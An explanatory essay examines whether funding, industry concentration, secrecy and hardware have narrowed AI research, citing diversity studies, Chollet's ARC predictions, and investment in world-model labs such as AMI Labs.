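A research field narrows when it pursues a smaller variety of approaches. Money can cause this by drawing people and grants to one approach, making results valuable enough to keep secret, and paying for hardware that suits only some methods.

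Researchers may choose the most popular approach even when the field would do better with more variety. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, cite a model of this problem by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In the model, someone who keeps working on an alternative bears the burden of doing so, but most of the benefit goes to other people if the main approach later fails.

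To find out whether AI research was narrowing, Klinger and colleagues sorted AI papers from a public archive into more than 500 topics. They measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed. One measure squares each topic's share of the papers and adds up the results, so a higher number means less variety. Four equal topics give 0.25, while one topic with 70 per cent of the papers and three with 10 per cent each give 0.52.

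On most of the measures, variety rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Some of the team's checks also showed a later decline. AI budgets grew throughout this period, so the rise is evidence against the idea that more money always narrows a field.

However, papers on translation, face recognition and medical scans cover three topics even if they all use the same kind of neural network. Topics connected with symbolic methods became less common over the period. The field may therefore have come to use a narrower range of methods while studying more subjects. The data also end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

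In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the technical terms in randomly chosen pairs of papers, including about 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025. A pair scores 0 if both papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they share none. The average score in computer science fell almost in a straight line, which means that papers became more alike. Bekkerman and colleagues think this happened because researchers have gathered around deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) and generative AI.

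The decline began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021, even though spending on language models has soared. It is also measured across all of computer science, so average variety could fall even if AI research stayed as varied as before. If AI grew from 20 to 40 per cent of all papers, for example, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4 to 16 per cent. Computer science papers have also adopted a more standard layout. Shared standard wording caused most of the apparent loss of variety in medicine, and it may have contributed in computer science too.

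Growth can also make new ideas harder to notice. In a 2021 study, Johan Chu and James Evans analysed citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that researchers in large fields kept citing papers that were already famous, and that new papers rarely joined them. Since money pays for more researchers, who write more papers, this is some of the best support for Chollet's argument. But the transformer took over language research within a few years of 2017, while AI was growing very fast, so a large field can still adopt a new idea quickly.

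### The move from universities to companies

If companies pursue fewer approaches than universities do, a shift of people and equipment to companies could narrow the field. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in a 2023 article, summarised by MIT Sloan, that the cost of modern AI research was pricing universities out. According to beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, almost 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates went to companies in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. By 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as universities' models.

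Industry's share of the research depends heavily on what is counted. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines who funded nearly 50,000 papers at ten leading AI conferences. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts papers on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the models themselves.

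| What is counted | Industry's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People with new AI doctorates who joined companies, 2020 | almost 70% | beSpacific |
| Conference papers that acknowledge company funding, 2018–2022 | 10% | Gnewuch and Ruas |
| Papers on foundation models | 22% | *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | over 90% | Stanford HAI |

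Universities still write most AI papers, but companies build nearly all notable models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that no notable model in 2024 came from a university. A professor can publish an unusual idea but would struggle to show that it works at the scale of a leading model.

Companies also have more influence than their share of papers suggests. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2 per cent of papers with no funding. Company-funded papers cited one another slightly more often than other papers did. They also tended to cite recent work, which could make older ideas easier to forget. However, companies probably fund the most promising projects, so their money may not be why these papers are highly cited.

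The evidence on whether companies pursue fewer approaches is mixed. When Klinger and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 papers, those involving companies were less varied on every measure. They then compared 188 individual organisations, adjusting for how much each published. On measures of how evenly papers are spread across topics, companies were narrower by a statistically significant margin in only three of 12 calculations. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford and other leading American universities, as well as Google and Microsoft. Moving a researcher from Stanford to Google may therefore have little effect on the variety of research.

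Ahmed said that many researchers had given up lines of work because they could not compete with industry. Whether this narrowed the field depends on what they gave up and what they did instead. If a professor stops trying to rival GPT-4 and turns to something companies ignore, the field becomes more varied.

### What secrecy costs

Chollet was right that leading companies had become more secretive. United Nations University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size and training time of some of their models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers use to grade developers' openness, recently fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University. Stanford HAI adds that transparency had improved the year before.

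Secrecy slows followers more than leaders, because a company can still use a discovery it hides. It slows improvement in the best models only if that improvement requires combining ideas that different companies hide from each other, or if companies repeat each other's mistakes because they hide their failures. Chollet said large laboratories had tried the ARC benchmark, done badly and published nothing, so others may have wasted time on the same methods.

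The delays caused by secrecy could add up, but a five-year delay would take a lot of secrecy. DeepSeek released its reasoning model four months after OpenAI announced one. If rivals usually need four months to rediscover a hidden idea, a five-year delay requires 15 such ideas in a row, with each one needed before anyone can start on the next. Some ideas may take much longer to rediscover, but outsiders can't measure the delay for an idea they have never heard of. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish many of their methods, so frontier research is not completely secret.

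### Hardware that suits one method

An idea may also fail because the available computers don't suit it. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, calls this the "hardware lottery". Klinger and colleagues explain that researchers had worked out many of the main ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s but could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s. Graphics chips turned out to suit neural networks well. Investors then paid for more data and better equipment for neural networks, which made other methods even less attractive.

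The transformer had the same advantage because it suits chips that do many calculations at once. A method that has to finish each step before choosing the next gains much less from these chips.

Neural networks won this lottery without large AI budgets, because gamers had paid for most of the chips' development. But AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment for similar methods, and any new approach has to compete with that spending. A new approach might need its own chips to do well, and few investors will pay for those chips before they see good results.

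Better hardware would not solve every problem with the alternatives. Chollet acknowledges that program synthesis suffers from a "combinatorial explosion". If a program can use any of 50 operations at each step, there are about 300 million possible five-step programs and nearly 100 quadrillion ten-step ones. Even a chip a thousand times faster would extend an exhaustive search by fewer than two steps. This is why Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search.

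Nobody seems to have measured how much the hardware lottery has delayed AI. Japan's logic machines show that special hardware for a different approach can also be a poor investment, since standard processors soon caught up with them.

### Would another approach have been faster?

Narrowing delays AGI only if one of the neglected approaches would have reached it sooner. Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year setback is plausible only if AGI is still a long way off. If AGI arrives in 2030, the estimate implies that it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025, which is very hard to believe because no approach was close in 2020. If AGI arrives in 2045, it would otherwise have arrived between 2035 and 2040, which nobody can rule out.

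A test result after the interview also went against Chollet. He had doubted that a language model would score 80 per cent on ARC within a year, but six months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5 per cent. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent earlier that year. Willison quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", which was close to what Chollet had said would change his mind about language models.

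The result also depended on money, because the version of o3 that scored 87.5 per cent used 172 times as much compute as a cheaper version. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ARC puzzles, so the test was not completely new to it. The 87.5 per cent score is for the first version of the test only, and Chollet's organisation has since released harder ones.

The disagreement in the interview was about how hard it would be to make models reason. Patel said optimists expected developers to add reasoning to language models within a couple of years, by rewarding chains of thought that led to correct answers. Chollet thought adding reasoning was the hard part and scaling was the easy part. Three months later, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. So one of the companies that Chollet had accused of holding the field back had produced an important new direction.

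Klinger and colleagues note that AlphaGo, the system from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with an older method of searching through possible moves. A company with a lot of money can try several methods and combine them, so counting companies or popular models may understate the variety of research within companies.

The mathematical results of 2026 are stronger evidence against the view that these models only retrieve what they have memorised. Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorise, and OpenAI's agents had none of the Navier–Stokes result. Systems that propose many steps and let a computer reject the failures also resemble the combination of neural networks and search that Chollet recommended in 2024 and compared to proving a theorem. Chollet may have been right about the method, but the large companies reached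 it by building on language models.

These successes show what the best-funded approach achieved, but they don't prove that language models are the fastest route to AGI, because nobody knows what program synthesis or world models would have achieved with the same money. Sutskever's point about the 1990s applies here too, since a good idea can look useless on a small computer.

Sutskever also thinks current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", who need far less data to learn a new skill. This weakness matters most if AGI means efficient learning, as Chollet defines it. If AGI means doing the full range of human cognitive work, a system that needs enormous amounts of training can still qualify. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence about language models and still disagree about whether the models have brought AGI closer.

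### Money for other approaches

The boom has also brought unusually large sums to researchers who reject the main approach. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. Investors included Nvidia, whose chips train most of today's language models. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reports that the company had about a dozen employees. Even with the 50 it planned to have within six months, it would have about $20 million per employee.

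World Labs, led by Fei-Fei Li, also works on world models and raised $1 billion. A smaller company, SpAItial, raised $13 million. Together with SSI, which raised $3 billion, and AMI Labs, they have raised just over $5 billion. AMI Labs' money alone would have paid for a programme like CIFAR's, at $500,000 a year, for about 2,000 years.

Some researchers have also moved away from language models. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who studied them for more than seven years before he felt the work was reaching a dead end. One person's career is weak evidence about the whole field, but it shows that money for language models doesn't keep every researcher working on them.

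These companies still receive a small share of AI spending. AMI Labs raised about as much as Anthropic spent on research compute in an average month in the first half of 2026. But a smaller share of a larger budget can still be more money. If a field's budget grows a hundredfold and the share for minority approaches falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, those approaches get five times as much money as before. With the parallelisation penalty λ at 0.5, they would progress about 2.2 times as fast. Their funding would fall only if their share dropped below 0.2 per cent.

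Higher prices reduce this benefit, because an unpopular laboratory has to pay the same rates for chips and staff as OpenAI. A minority approach can also lose its best people even if its funding grows. In the earlier example with five approaches, the danger came from moving everyone to one of them, and investors can't prevent that just by paying for computers.

Public programmes offer less money but reach more people. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the NAIRR Pilot, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Yet about 71 per cent of the users of shared national computing between 2014 and 2023 came from the country's most research-intensive universities. Researchers elsewhere may have equally unusual ideas but much less chance to test them.

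The private money has gone mostly to people who were already famous, such as Li, Sutskever and LeCun. World models are themselves neural networks, so they depart less from the main approach than program synthesis or symbolic AI does. Investors may also find it harder to tell which companies are trying something new. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.
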